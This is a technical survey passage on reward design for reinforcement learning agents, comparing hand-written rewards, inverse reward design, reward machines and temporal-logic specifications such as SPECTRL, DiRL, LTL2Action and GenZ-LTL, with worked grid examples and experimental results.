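Reward values chosen by intuition can easily be wrong, even when they rank the outcomes sensibly. On a standard test grid with a lava cell and γ = 0.9, a designer might choose −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. But wandering forever then returns −9, so the agent does better to end the episode in lava for −1. When Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 random rewards that all ranked lava below background and background below the goal, 90.5 per cent led to a policy that another policy beat. One policy beats another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better at some point.

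Rewards that satisfy the inequality never lead to a policy that another policy beats, whatever the transition probabilities. In the slip example, *a*<sub>2</sub> beats *a*<sub>1</sub> once bad states end the run, so with rewards of −1 for a bad state, 0 for a background state and 1 for the goal, the agent will always choose *a*<sub>2</sub>. The programmer needs to know the discount factor and which states are goals and obstacles, but not how likely the agent is to slip.

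The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because many pairs of policies are not comparable. The short route past the plants is more likely to have succeeded after four moves, but the detour is more likely to succeed eventually. Zhou and colleagues deliberately express no preference between such policies. But the choice matters to a person who cares only about the plants, and the agent's choice still depends on the building. With rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent takes a detour that succeeds 99 per cent of the time if it is up to 24 moves long. If the detour is 26 moves long, the agent takes the four-move route, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

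This remaining dependence comes from discounting. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and later rewards count in full, the expected return is the probability of success. The seven-line coffee code would then rank routes as the formula does in every building. But many learning algorithms need a discount factor below 1, which makes the agent prefer fast routes. To make learning possible, Littman and colleagues let the operators in their logic expire at random, which creates a similar preference.

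*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Littman also co-wrote, proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments and yet have none that works in all of them. The environments share the same states and actions but can differ in their transition probabilities and discount factor. Here a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function is suitable if all of those policies have the highest possible return and all others have less.

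If only one policy is acceptable and the agent can reach every state, the programmer can avoid this problem by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. This works regardless of the transitions, but it requires knowing the right action in every state, which is what the agent was supposed to learn. The problem arises when several policies must have exactly equal value and others must have lower value.

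If a finite list of environments has a shared reward function, an efficient algorithm can find one. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and then solves for rewards that rank every acceptable policy above those variants. The designer needs the exact transition probabilities of every environment on the list. The theorem proves only that some tasks have no shared reward, and doesn't establish how common they are in practice. It also covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action, so a flag can sometimes help here too.

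### Rewards tuned to the environments at hand

In practice, programmers rarely know the transition probabilities, and they test their rewards on whatever environments they have. In the experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent, Booth and colleagues asked for a reward that would work whichever corners held the food and water. Of the submitted rewards, 83 per cent were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent were valid when they were in opposite corners.

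One participant set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and −0.05 when it was both. The agent's best policy is the intended one when the food is close to the water. But if the food is in the far corner, the agent does better by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 on most steps, because it will often have to go back to drink before it has eaten much. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea.

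Several different rewards will usually produce the right behavior in a given environment, and testing there doesn't show which of them will work in another. In the slip example, penalties of 0.2 and 5 both produce the right choice at a slip probability of 0.1, so a programmer who tests only at that probability won't discover that the penalty of 0.2 fails at 0.15.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if an agent following it would score well on the true reward in the training environment. In symbols, the probability of writing the weights *w̃* when the true weights are *w*\* is proportional to exp(β*V*), where *V* is the true reward that an agent following *w̃* can expect in training, and β measures how reliable the designer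 is. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of plausible true weights from the written ones.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the simulated designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava. Under inverse reward design, the robot can't infer the weight on lava from the written reward, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. It therefore plans for the worst plausible weight and goes around the lava.

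In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The literal robot could be drawn to those cells, while the robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the raw observations into terrain types. The classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design had to explain behaviour based on the classified terrain, which is not a linear function of the raw observations. This was difficult because it had to find linear weights that matched the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

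These tests used a simulated designer, and all the rewards were weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. A temporal specification that doesn't mention lava would leave the same gap, so this kind of failure is not specific to reward code.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extended the idea to several training environments. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all of them, but a change that fixes the reward in one environment often breaks it in another. In independent reward design, they write a separate reward for each environment, and the system infers a common reward from these. In the slip example, a designer might choose a penalty of 0.2 for a slip probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.6 for a slip probability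 of 0.15. Neither penalty has to work in both environments, but together they suggest a penalty above 0.48, which works in both.

Ratner and colleagues compared the two procedures in a study with 30 people on grid maps and another with 60 people on a simulated robot arm, and every participant tried both procedures. On the arm, participants used sliders to set weights for the distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4 per cent less time, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. In new environments, its rewards also had 69.8 per cent less regret, which is the amount by which the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward.

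Statistical inference accounted for only part of the improvement. When Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to rewards designed for all environments at once, those rewards improved, but designing rewards independently still led to significantly less regret.

In further grid studies, the advantage of independent design was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, designers had to balance them all at once under either procedure, and the two procedures performed about the same. With only two, the designers' choice was trivial. Independent design saved time with five maps, but the difference in time was not significant with three, seven or nine.

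These studies also suggest why an easy success can mislead. Regret in new environments was highest when many different rewards produced the right behaviour on each training map and many of them worked on all the maps. Finding a reward that worked took longer on harder maps, but those maps revealed more about the true reward.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, which made their job easier than most designers' because they didn't have to decide what good behaviour looked like. A hidden true reward had generated those paths, so a reward that worked across the environments was guaranteed to exist. Independent design can't help when no such reward exists, as with a penalty for every bad step and a slip probability of 0.3. The studies compared two ways of writing rewards but did not test temporal specifications.

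Adding more test environments helps only if they expose faults in the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that selects new environments for the designer to check. In simulations with an artificial designer, this method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by a measure of difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles, where the reward led the autonomous car to crash.

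More recent systems often don't reuse rewards. The language-model systems compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* write a new one for each task, using a description of the task and information about the environment, often including its source code. This makes rewriting easier, but a reward written using one environment's code may depend on that environment's details just as much as a hand-tuned one.

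## How is a formula turned into a reward, and does training with it work better?

A learning algorithm needs a number after each action, but a formula only separates runs that succeed from runs that fail. Most methods translate the formula into an automaton, run it alongside the environment, and give a reward when it reaches an accepting mode. Others skip the automaton and base the reward on how strongly a run satisfies the formula.

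### Translating the coffee formula

The specification for the coffee task was:

**(not plant) until (coffee and ((not plant) until office))**

Let *F* stand for the whole formula and *G* for its inner part, "(not plant) until office". The automaton keeps track of what remains of *F* as the run goes on. To find its modes, one can unfold *until* a step at a time: "φ until ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next step. Starting from *F*, the possible labels have these effects:

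- After an empty label or {office}, the agent has no coffee and has broken nothing, so all of *F* remains.
- After {coffee}, the agent can succeed by going on to the office, which leaves *G*, or by visiting a coffee machine again later, which leaves *F*. Every run that satisfies *F* also satisfies *G*, so "*F* or *G*" reduces to *G*.
- After {plant}, *F* is false whatever happens next.

Once only *G* remains, {office} makes it true, {plant} makes it false, and any other label leaves it as it was. This gives four modes:

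| Mode | What remains | Empty label | coffee | office | plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | *F* | stay | go to Carrying | stay | go to Failed |
| Carrying | *G* | stay | stay | go to Delivered | go to Failed |
| Delivered (accepting) | nothing | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| Failed | success is impossible | stay | stay | stay | stay |

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, drew the same four modes by hand for this task. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, describe how software can produce them from a formula in two steps. A program first converts the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, though the automaton can be far larger than the formula. Adding rewards to the automaton's transitions then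 turns it into a reward machine. The same method works for regular expressions and several other languages, so they propose reward machines as a common format.

### Pairing the automaton with the environment

During training, the agent's state is a pair made up of its position and the automaton's mode. After each move, the labelling function produces a label, and the automaton changes mode accordingly. The successful run from the earlier sections looks like this:

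| Move | New cell | Label | New mode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | – | Empty-handed | – |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | Carrying | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | – | Carrying | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | – | Carrying | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | Delivered | 1 |

A run ends when the automaton reaches Delivered or Failed, so the agent acts only in the other two modes, which replace the `has_coffee` flag. With a reward of 1 for entering Delivered, the automaton does the same thing as the original seven lines of code.

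The reward is also as rare as before. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out this problem for reward machines generated from temporal specifications in general.

### Computing shaping from the automaton

The automaton can supply a potential function Φ for the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. Imagine an agent that could choose any transition it liked in the automaton. From Carrying it could earn 1 on the next step, and from Empty-handed it could earn 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9 if γ = 0.9. Setting Φ to these values, and to 0 for the two modes that end the run, gives the following rewards:

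| Transition | Original reward + γΦ(new mode) − Φ(old mode) |
|---|---|
| Staying Empty-handed | 0 + 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Staying in Carrying | 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Breaking a plant while Empty-handed | 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Breaking a plant while Carrying | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The result looks like the repaired coffee code, with penalties for moving and for plants, but nobody had to choose the numbers. Like any potential-based shaping, it leaves the best policy unchanged. The return of the run above falls from 0.73 to −0.17, and every other run that ends also loses 0.9.

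This shaping rewards the agent for reaching the coffee machine but doesn't help the agent find it, because a step towards it gets the same 0.09 penalty as a step away. Adalat and Belardinelli raise this objection to shaping based on reward machines, which considers paths through the reward machine but ignores the states and actions of the environment.

### Reward machines and counterfactual updates

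Toro Icarte and colleagues' main idea was to give the learning algorithm access to the reward machine. Normally, the algorithm can only query the reward function for the reward in the current situation. But a person had to write that function, so there is little reason to hide it from the algorithm.

Their algorithm, QRM, builds on Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate *q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′* and receives reward *r*, the algorithm shifts the estimate towards *r* + γ max *q*(*s′*, *a′*), where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. QRM keeps a separate set of estimates for each mode *u* of the machine, and updates all of them after every move:

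*q*<sub>u</sub>(*s*, *a*) moves towards *r*<sub>u</sub> + γ max *q*<sub>u′</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)

Here, *r*<sub>u</sub> is the reward the machine would have given in mode *u*, and *u′* is the mode it would have moved to. These updates are counterfactual because the machine was in only one mode.

Suppose the agent moves down from cell (4, 5) into the office without coffee. It earns nothing, and ordinary Q-learning learns little from the move. QRM also uses the row for Carrying, where the label {office} leads to Delivered and a reward of 1. It therefore raises its estimate of the value of moving down from cell (4, 5) with coffee, so the agent learns the last step of the delivery before it has fetched coffee.

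Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM on four tasks in the office, ten crafting tasks on a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, and ten tasks in which an agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The machine gave a reward of 1 for completing a task and no other reward. In the office, QRM quickly learned to solve every task optimally, while Q-learning had not found the optimal policies after 50,000 steps. A neural-network version of QRM also did better on the ball tasks, where the state consists of continuous positions and speeds.

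They also tested hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each event, such as reaching a coffee machine. These methods learned quickly but ended up with worse policies. A skill trained to reach coffee as fast as possible leads to the nearest machine, even if another one is closer to the office.

Q-learning and the hierarchical methods also had access to the machine's mode, so memory doesn't explain why QRM did better. But QRM used every move to update its estimates for all the tasks, while Q-learning trained on each task separately, so part of QRM's lead may come from sharing experience between tasks. No method trained on a hand-shaped reward, so the experiments don't show that reward machines beat well-written reward code.

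Reward machines also can't count without bound, because they have a finite number of modes. No reward machine can express a reward that depends on how many cups the agent has delivered so far, whereas reward code needs only an integer variable to do this.

### Robustness scores

A different way to give more frequent guidance is to measure how close a run comes to satisfying the formula. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, introduced truncated LTL for this purpose. It applies to finite runs, and its basic facts are inequalities, such as "the distance to the goal is below 0.2". Each inequality has a margin, and the following rules combine the margins into a robustness score:

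| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| *f* < *c* | *c* − *f* |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ at any step |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ at any step |

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. Take the formula "eventually (distance to goal < 0.2) and always (distance to obstacle > 0.5)" and a run of three steps:

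| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Margin: 0.2 − distance | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | largest: 0.1 |
| Distance to obstacle | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.8 | |
| Margin: distance − 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | smallest: 0.05 |

The "and" takes the smaller of 0.1 and 0.05, so the run satisfies the formula with a score of 0.05. If the agent had passed the obstacle at a distance of 0.4, the score would have been −0.1.

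Only the weakest part of the run affects the score. Stopping exactly on the goal would raise the goal margin to 0.2, but the score would stay at 0.05. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training concentrates on whatever currently limits the agent. The drawback is that the rules compare margins in different units, so the designer still has to choose scales, though no longer weights. For one robot, Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's margins by hand because its position ran from 0 to 100 and would otherwise have dominated the other parts of the formula.

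Li and colleagues compared a robustness reward with two kinds of hand-written reward, sparse and dense, on a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to reach a goal without touching two obstacles, and in the other it had to visit three goals in order among three obstacles. For the single goal, the sparse reward gave 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward was a weighted sum that decreased with distance from the goal and increased with distance from the obstacles. They tried a grid of weights for this sum and reported the best.

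With one goal, the tuned weighted sum did about as well as the robustness reward. With three goals, the robustness reward did much better, and the sparse reward did not produce a useful policy.

They then trained a real robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to eventually reach the slot, and to keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. After 80 rounds of ten attempts each, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. The policy trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

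Li and colleagues wrote the rival rewards themselves, and these were not especially strong. The weighted sum for the arm keeps rewarding distance from an obstacle even when the arm is well clear of it, while the formula only requires the arm to stay outside. The toaster reward pulls the gripper towards the slot and pushes it away from the toaster that contains the slot. A more natural design would penalise distance from the goal and add a penalty only inside an obstacle, but they did not test one. They also judged the simulated policies by their robustness scores, which only one of the competing agents had trained to maximise. They did this because returns on different scales can't be compared directly, but the share of runs that satisfied the formula would have been a more neutral measure. The toaster trials do count successes, though they tuned the weights for the hand-written reward manually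 because a full search on a physical robot was not feasible.

### SPECTRL and DiRL

Robustness scores measure progress but don't provide memory, while a plain automaton provides memory but only coarse shaping. SPECTRL, the 2019 system by Jothimurugan and colleagues, combines the two. Its language has four constructions: "achieve *b*", "φ ensuring *b*", "φ₁; φ₂" for doing one task and then another, and "φ₁ or φ₂". The coffee task becomes:

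**(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring (avoid plants)**

The compiler turns this into an automaton with registers, which are stored numbers that record how well the run has met each condition so far. When a run reaches a final mode, its score is the smallest of these numbers. A run that stops short in mode *q* gets partial credit:

score = α + 2*C*(*d*<sub>q</sub> − *D*) + *L*

In this formula, α measures how close the run came to leaving mode *q* for the next one, and *C* is an upper limit on the size of α. *d*<sub>q</sub> is the number of transitions on the longest path from the start to *q*, and *D* is the largest *d*<sub>q</sub> of any mode. *L* is lower than the score of every finished run.

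A simpler version of the task, without the plants, has three modes in a row, so *D* = 2. Let α be 1 minus the distance to the next target, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. No distance on the 12-by-9 floor exceeds 11, so *C* can be 10, and *L* can be 0. A run that comes within three cells of the coffee machine but never reaches it scores −2 + 20 × (0 − 2) = −42. A run that fetches the coffee and comes within five cells of the office scores −4 + 20 × (1 − 2) = −24. Any run that fetches the coffee scores at least −30, which is higher than the −39 maximum for runs that don't. The agent gets credit for approaching the current target, but can never gain by staying near it instead of moving on.

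If one run scored higher than another before this shaping, it still does afterwards. The best policy therefore stays the same when actions have deterministic outcomes. It may change when outcomes are random, although Jothimurugan and colleagues found that the method worked well in their experiments.

The SPECTRL experiments used a simulated robot that moves around a plane with limited fuel. The seven specifications ranged from reaching one target to visiting five in order, always while avoiding a square obstacle. SPECTRL's success rate approached 100 per cent in all five training runs for the five simpler specifications, and in four of the five runs for the sequences of four and five targets. SPECTRL was compared with robustness scores from truncated LTL and a method for learning under constraints. Both struggled with three or more targets in a row because their policies depended only on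 the robot's current state, while the right move at one point on the route depends on whether the robot has already visited an earlier target.

This appears to conflict with the arm experiment, where robustness scores worked for reaching three goals in order. They probably worked there because Li and colleagues used a policy with separate parameters for every time step, which can head for one goal early and another late without any record of what it has done. In the SPECTRL experiment, a single neural network had to choose actions from the current position and fuel level.

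Jothimurugan and colleagues did not include a hand-written reward, so their results compare ways of using a specification. They also ran SPECTRL without its partial credit. The agent then had the same memory but learned only if it completed a task by chance, which seldom happened with long sequences, so memory alone was not enough.

Their later system, DiRL, treats a specification as a route-planning problem. The compiler builds a graph whose points are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks, and DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge. If the policy for an edge succeeds with probability *P*, the edge has a weight of −log *P*. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed.

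In one example, the agent starts in the corner of a floor with nine rooms and must pass through either the top-left or the bottom-right room to reach the top-right room. Suppose both legs of the route through the top left succeed 90 per cent of the time, while those through the bottom right succeed 99 and 10 per cent of the time. The total costs are 0.21 through the top left and 2.31 through the bottom right. An agent that judged only the first leg would choose the bottom-right room and take the worse route. DiRL finds the better route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, and trains a policy for an edge only when the search needs its cost.

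Jothimurugan and colleagues report that the experience DiRL needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the specification. SPECTRL, robustness scores, QRM and a newer algorithm for reward machines did worse by comparison as the specifications grew. DiRL has an advantage it would not have on a physical robot, because it assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. Here, too, the improvement was over other methods for structured tasks, and it came from planning over the graph.

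### Quantitative reward monitors

In truncated LTL, the robustness score is computed only at the end of a run. Adalat and Belardinelli's quantitative reward monitors instead update a score after every step. Each atomic proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The degree of "φ and ψ" is the lower of their two degrees, and the degree of "not φ" is 1 minus the degree of φ. A monitor for "eventually φ" stores the highest degree of φ so far, and a monitor for "always φ" stores the lowest. After each step, the agent receives the stored value multiplied by a weight. If the run violates a safety formula, a fixed penalty replaces all the rewards for the rest of the run.

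The experiments used 12 standard test environments and three rewards: the one supplied with the environment, a monitor that recognises only true and false, and a quantitative monitor. A separate function, hidden from the agent, measured how much of the task it had completed at the end of each episode. The table gives the averages over training, in per cent:

| Environment | Supplied reward | True/false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
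|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | **99.1** | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cart pole | **44.7** | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain car | 39.8 | 37.0 | **42.3** |
| Pendulum | **74.4** | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen lake | 58.9 | **62.2** | 59.0 |
| Cliff walking | **85.3** | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | **71.2** | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal walker | **16.8** | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | **57.5** | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island navigation | **96.8** | 76.4 | 76.7 |
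| Conveyor belt | **61.0** | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | **53.2** |

The quantitative monitor beat the true/false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, which is strong evidence that graded feedback helps. But the supplied reward did best in nine. Other people had written nearly all of the supplied rewards for widely used test problems, though Adalat and Belardinelli added a term to the cart pole reward for reaching a target position. The supplied rewards are therefore a tougher and more independent comparison than rewards written for this study.

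Some of the supplied rewards had the advantage of using information about the environment that the specifications did not, because Adalat and Belardinelli restricted the specifications to what the agent could observe. Most of the tasks also involve little ordering of events, so they were a poor test of temporal logic's strengths. On taxi, where the order matters, the supplied reward still led by 18 points.

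These specifications also look a lot like reward code. Littman and colleagues wrote the taxi task as a single formula, but Adalat and Belardinelli use a list of weighted formulas, with weights that include 100 for reaching the goal, 30 for reaching the passenger, −50 for hitting a wall and −1 for each step. Someone had to choose these weights, as in a weighted sum.

Hints also reappear in the specifications. On mountain car, one of the two environments where the quantitative monitor came first, its specification gives reaching the goal a weight of 50 and speed a weight of 25. Adalat and Belardinelli call speed a heuristic and leave it out when they measure task completion. The true/false monitor has no such hint, so comparing the two monitors on mountain car also tests the effect of the hint. The same is true of acrobot, where the true/false monitor did worst.

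### Reward machines with signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic applies to measurements that vary continuously, and its operators carry time limits, as in "eventually, between steps 100 and 200". Its robustness scores follow the same minimum and maximum rules. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses signal temporal logic formulas to trigger the transitions of hand-designed reward machines.

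In their first test, an agent on a grid had to pick up a key and open a door. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the environment's own reward for opening the door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, the average reward over five training runs was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 without it. Episodes averaged 27 steps with the reward machine and 926 without it. On the 7-by-7 grid, there was almost no difference.

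A successful agent earns close to 1 and a failed one earns 0, so these averages and their spread are consistent with the plain agent solving the task in one of five runs on the 12-by-12 grid, two on the 11-by-11 grid, all five on the 7-by-7 grid and only one on the smallest grid, 6 by 6. Difficulty therefore did not simply increase with size, though with only five runs per grid, chance could explain much of the variation.

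The baseline is also a weak example of reward code. Plain PPO did not receive the machine's mode as input, and it got a reward only at the door. A programmer would ordinarily try a one-time bonus for picking up the key and a flag for holding it, but the experiment included neither. So the experiment can't show whether the machine helped through memory, its own rewards or the logic.

The second test required a cart to carry an upright pole to a region on the left, then to a region on the right, and stay there. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues set the reward to 1 per step at the start, 2 after the cart reached the left region and 10 while it was in the right one. Some agents learned to stay on the left and collect 2 per step, even though moving on would have earned far more. So the researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left half of the track for 300 steps,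 starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without the second machine remained at about 800.

This is the same cycle of trial, exploit and patch that reward code goes through. The patch took one line of temporal logic, but a counter and an `if` statement would have produced the same stopping rule and therefore the same training. In a third test, simulated motorway driving, the researchers again tuned rewards and penalties to balance speed, safety and keeping to the right lane.

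### Memory, visible structure and declarative form

After translation, the learning algorithm receives only states, modes and rewards. If a programmer wrote the same four modes and rewards for the coffee task by hand, training would be identical. The declarative form can therefore speed up learning only by supplying something that the hand-written code lacks.

Memory accounts for the largest differences on ordered tasks. In the SPECTRL experiments, SPECTRL and the robustness method both started from a formal specification, and the gap between them was clearest on tasks that needed memory. SPECTRL also had its own shaping and a separate network for each mode, so memory does not explain the whole gap. Ordinary code can provide memory with a flag, as long as the programmer also lets the agent observe the flag.

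The benefit of visible structure is clearest in the QRM experiments, where all the methods had the same memory and rewards. This structure doesn't have to come from a formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed their machines directly, and even the seven-line coffee code would be enough if `has_coffee` were an input to the reward function. After each move, the learner could call the function with the flag set to False and then to True, and update its estimates for both cases.

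Graded feedback explains why SPECTRL did better with partial credit than without it, and it probably explains most of the gap between the two kinds of monitor. In both systems, people wrote the functions that measure closeness to a goal. They could have used the same functions in reward code and combined them with minimums and maximums instead of a weighted sum.

Programmatic rewards take this approach without temporal logic. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), an engineer writes the structure of a reward as a program but leaves the amounts blank, and an algorithm infers them from expert demonstrations. The program makes the subgoals explicit, as a specification would, and the engineer avoids the tuning that the weighted formulas for taxi and mountain car still required.

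None of these experiments tested the declarative form directly by giving a hand-written reward the same flags, distance functions and learning algorithm as one compiled from a formula. If the programmer and the compiler produced the same modes and rewards, training would work equally well with either version, and any advantage of the formula would have to come from people making fewer mistakes when they write it.

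## Do specifications carry over to new tasks and environments?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent trained on the same task that it later had to perform. If the office wanted mail instead of coffee, someone would have to write a new formula and train the agent again. Formulas would be more useful if an agent could take a new one and carry it out straight away. Many papers describe this as generalisation, but the word can mean three things:

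- a formula keeps its meaning in a new environment;
- a trained policy follows a formula that it never met in training;
- a trained policy still works after its environment changes.

The coffee formula keeps its meaning on any floor with coffee machines, plants and an office, as long as a labelling function can recognise them there. Littman and colleagues illustrated this environment independence with slip probabilities, and the original seven lines of reward code have it too. But environment independence doesn't make a policy portable. An agent that learned one action for each of the 108 cells will take its old route after someone moves the plants, and may walk into them. The formula still correctly classifies that run as a failure. The same agent can't follow a formula about mail, because it only learned to fetch coffee.

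Most work on generalisation is about unfamiliar formulas. The usual approach is to train one policy on many tasks, with a description of the current task as an extra input. Formulas suit this well. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that people must write a reward function for each instruction in ordinary language, whereas a program can generate formulas at random and work out the rewards from their meaning. One of the paper's two families of tasks contains more than 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> formulas. A programmer could also generate tasks from a reward function with parameters, such as a list of items to fetch and a list of things to avoid, though this would itself be a small specification language.

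### LTL2Action: rewriting the formula

LTL2Action gives the agent a new random formula in every training episode. The agent earns 1 for satisfying it and −1 for violating it. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula so that it describes only what the agent still has to do. Progression unfolds *until* one step at a time, as the translation of the coffee formula into an automaton does.

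Suppose the office will accept either coffee or mail:

**(not plant) until ((coffee or mail) and ((not plant) until office))**

Let *H* stand for the whole formula and *G* for "(not plant) until office". On the five-cell run from the earlier sections, progression gives:

| Step | Label | What remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | *H* | 0 |
| 1 | coffee | *G* | 0 |
| 2 | – | *G* | 0 |
| 3 | – | *G* | 0 |
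| 4 | office | true | 1 |

If the agent steps on a plant before it has finished, the formula becomes false and the agent earns −1.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) notes that each progressed formula corresponds to a state of an automaton. These states are the modes described in the previous section. Unlike a mode's number, which has meaning only within its own automaton, a formula such as "(not plant) until office" means the same thing in every task where it appears. A policy that takes the formula as input can therefore reuse what it learned about *G* in other tasks.

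LTL2Action feeds the formula to a graph neural network as a tree. The tree for *H* has 11 nodes, one for each occurrence of an operator or proposition. Each node starts with a list of numbers that identifies its symbol. In each round, every node combines its numbers with those of the nodes below it, until the numbers at the top summarise the whole formula. The policy uses this summary and the agent's observation to choose an action.

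Vaezipoor and colleagues tested LTL2Action on a 7-by-7 grid where 12 letters each appear twice in random places. In one family of tasks, the agent had to reach some letters in order while avoiding others. The training formulas were nested up to three levels deep, and the test formulas up to six. LTL2Action's average total reward was 0.98 on both. A network that read the original formula without progression scored 0.32 on the training tasks and −0.03 on the deeper ones. LTL2Action's score fell to 0.57 when tasks went from two parallel sequences to three.

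### GenZ-LTL: one subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which translates a formula into an automaton and gives the policy only the next step.

For the coffee-or-mail task, the automaton starts in the mode Empty-handed, which offers two subgoals: reach coffee while avoiding plants, or reach mail while avoiding plants. The agent has learned to estimate how well it can reach each target from its current cell and how badly it risks breaking the constraint on the way. It picks the subgoal with the better balance of reachability and risk, which in cell (4, 6) would probably be the coffee machine one cell to its left. Once the agent has the coffee, the automaton moves to Carrying, where the only subgoal is to reach the office while avoiding plants.

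The agent switches to the mail if it can't reach the coffee machine within a time limit, which is set from its performance in training. Guo and colleagues tested this with a subgoal that was impossible to reach, and the four rival methods tended to get stuck on it.

In training, the agent practises randomly chosen subgoals and never sees a formula. Two features help this practice carry over to new tasks. First, GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. Training adjusts the weight on violations separately for different states, so nobody has to choose a number like the 6 for a broken plant. Second, the policy's input is simpler. The obvious encoding of subgoals over 12 letters takes 12 + 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,108, yes-or-no values. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two sensor readings, one for whatever the agent must reach and one for whatever it must avoid, so the policy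 doesn't distinguish coffee from mail when they play the same role. This only works if the agent senses every kind of object in the same way.

### When the next step depends on later ones

A policy given only the next subgoal can make a choice that prevents it from completing the rest of the task. Vaezipoor and colleagues give an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room contains a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green square. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal chances. The next subgoal is blue in both cases, so an agent given only that subgoal picks the right room half the time. LTL2Action uses the whole formula and learned to solve both tasks. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) reports the same 50 per cent limit in a grid with one-way conveyor belts.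 Its own method, which also takes the later steps into account, overcame that limit.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL is short-sighted. It may fail on a formula that the agent could have satisfied by choosing a different subgoal earlier. But giving the agent the whole formula has a drawback too, because a long new formula is an unfamiliar input even if every step in it is familiar.

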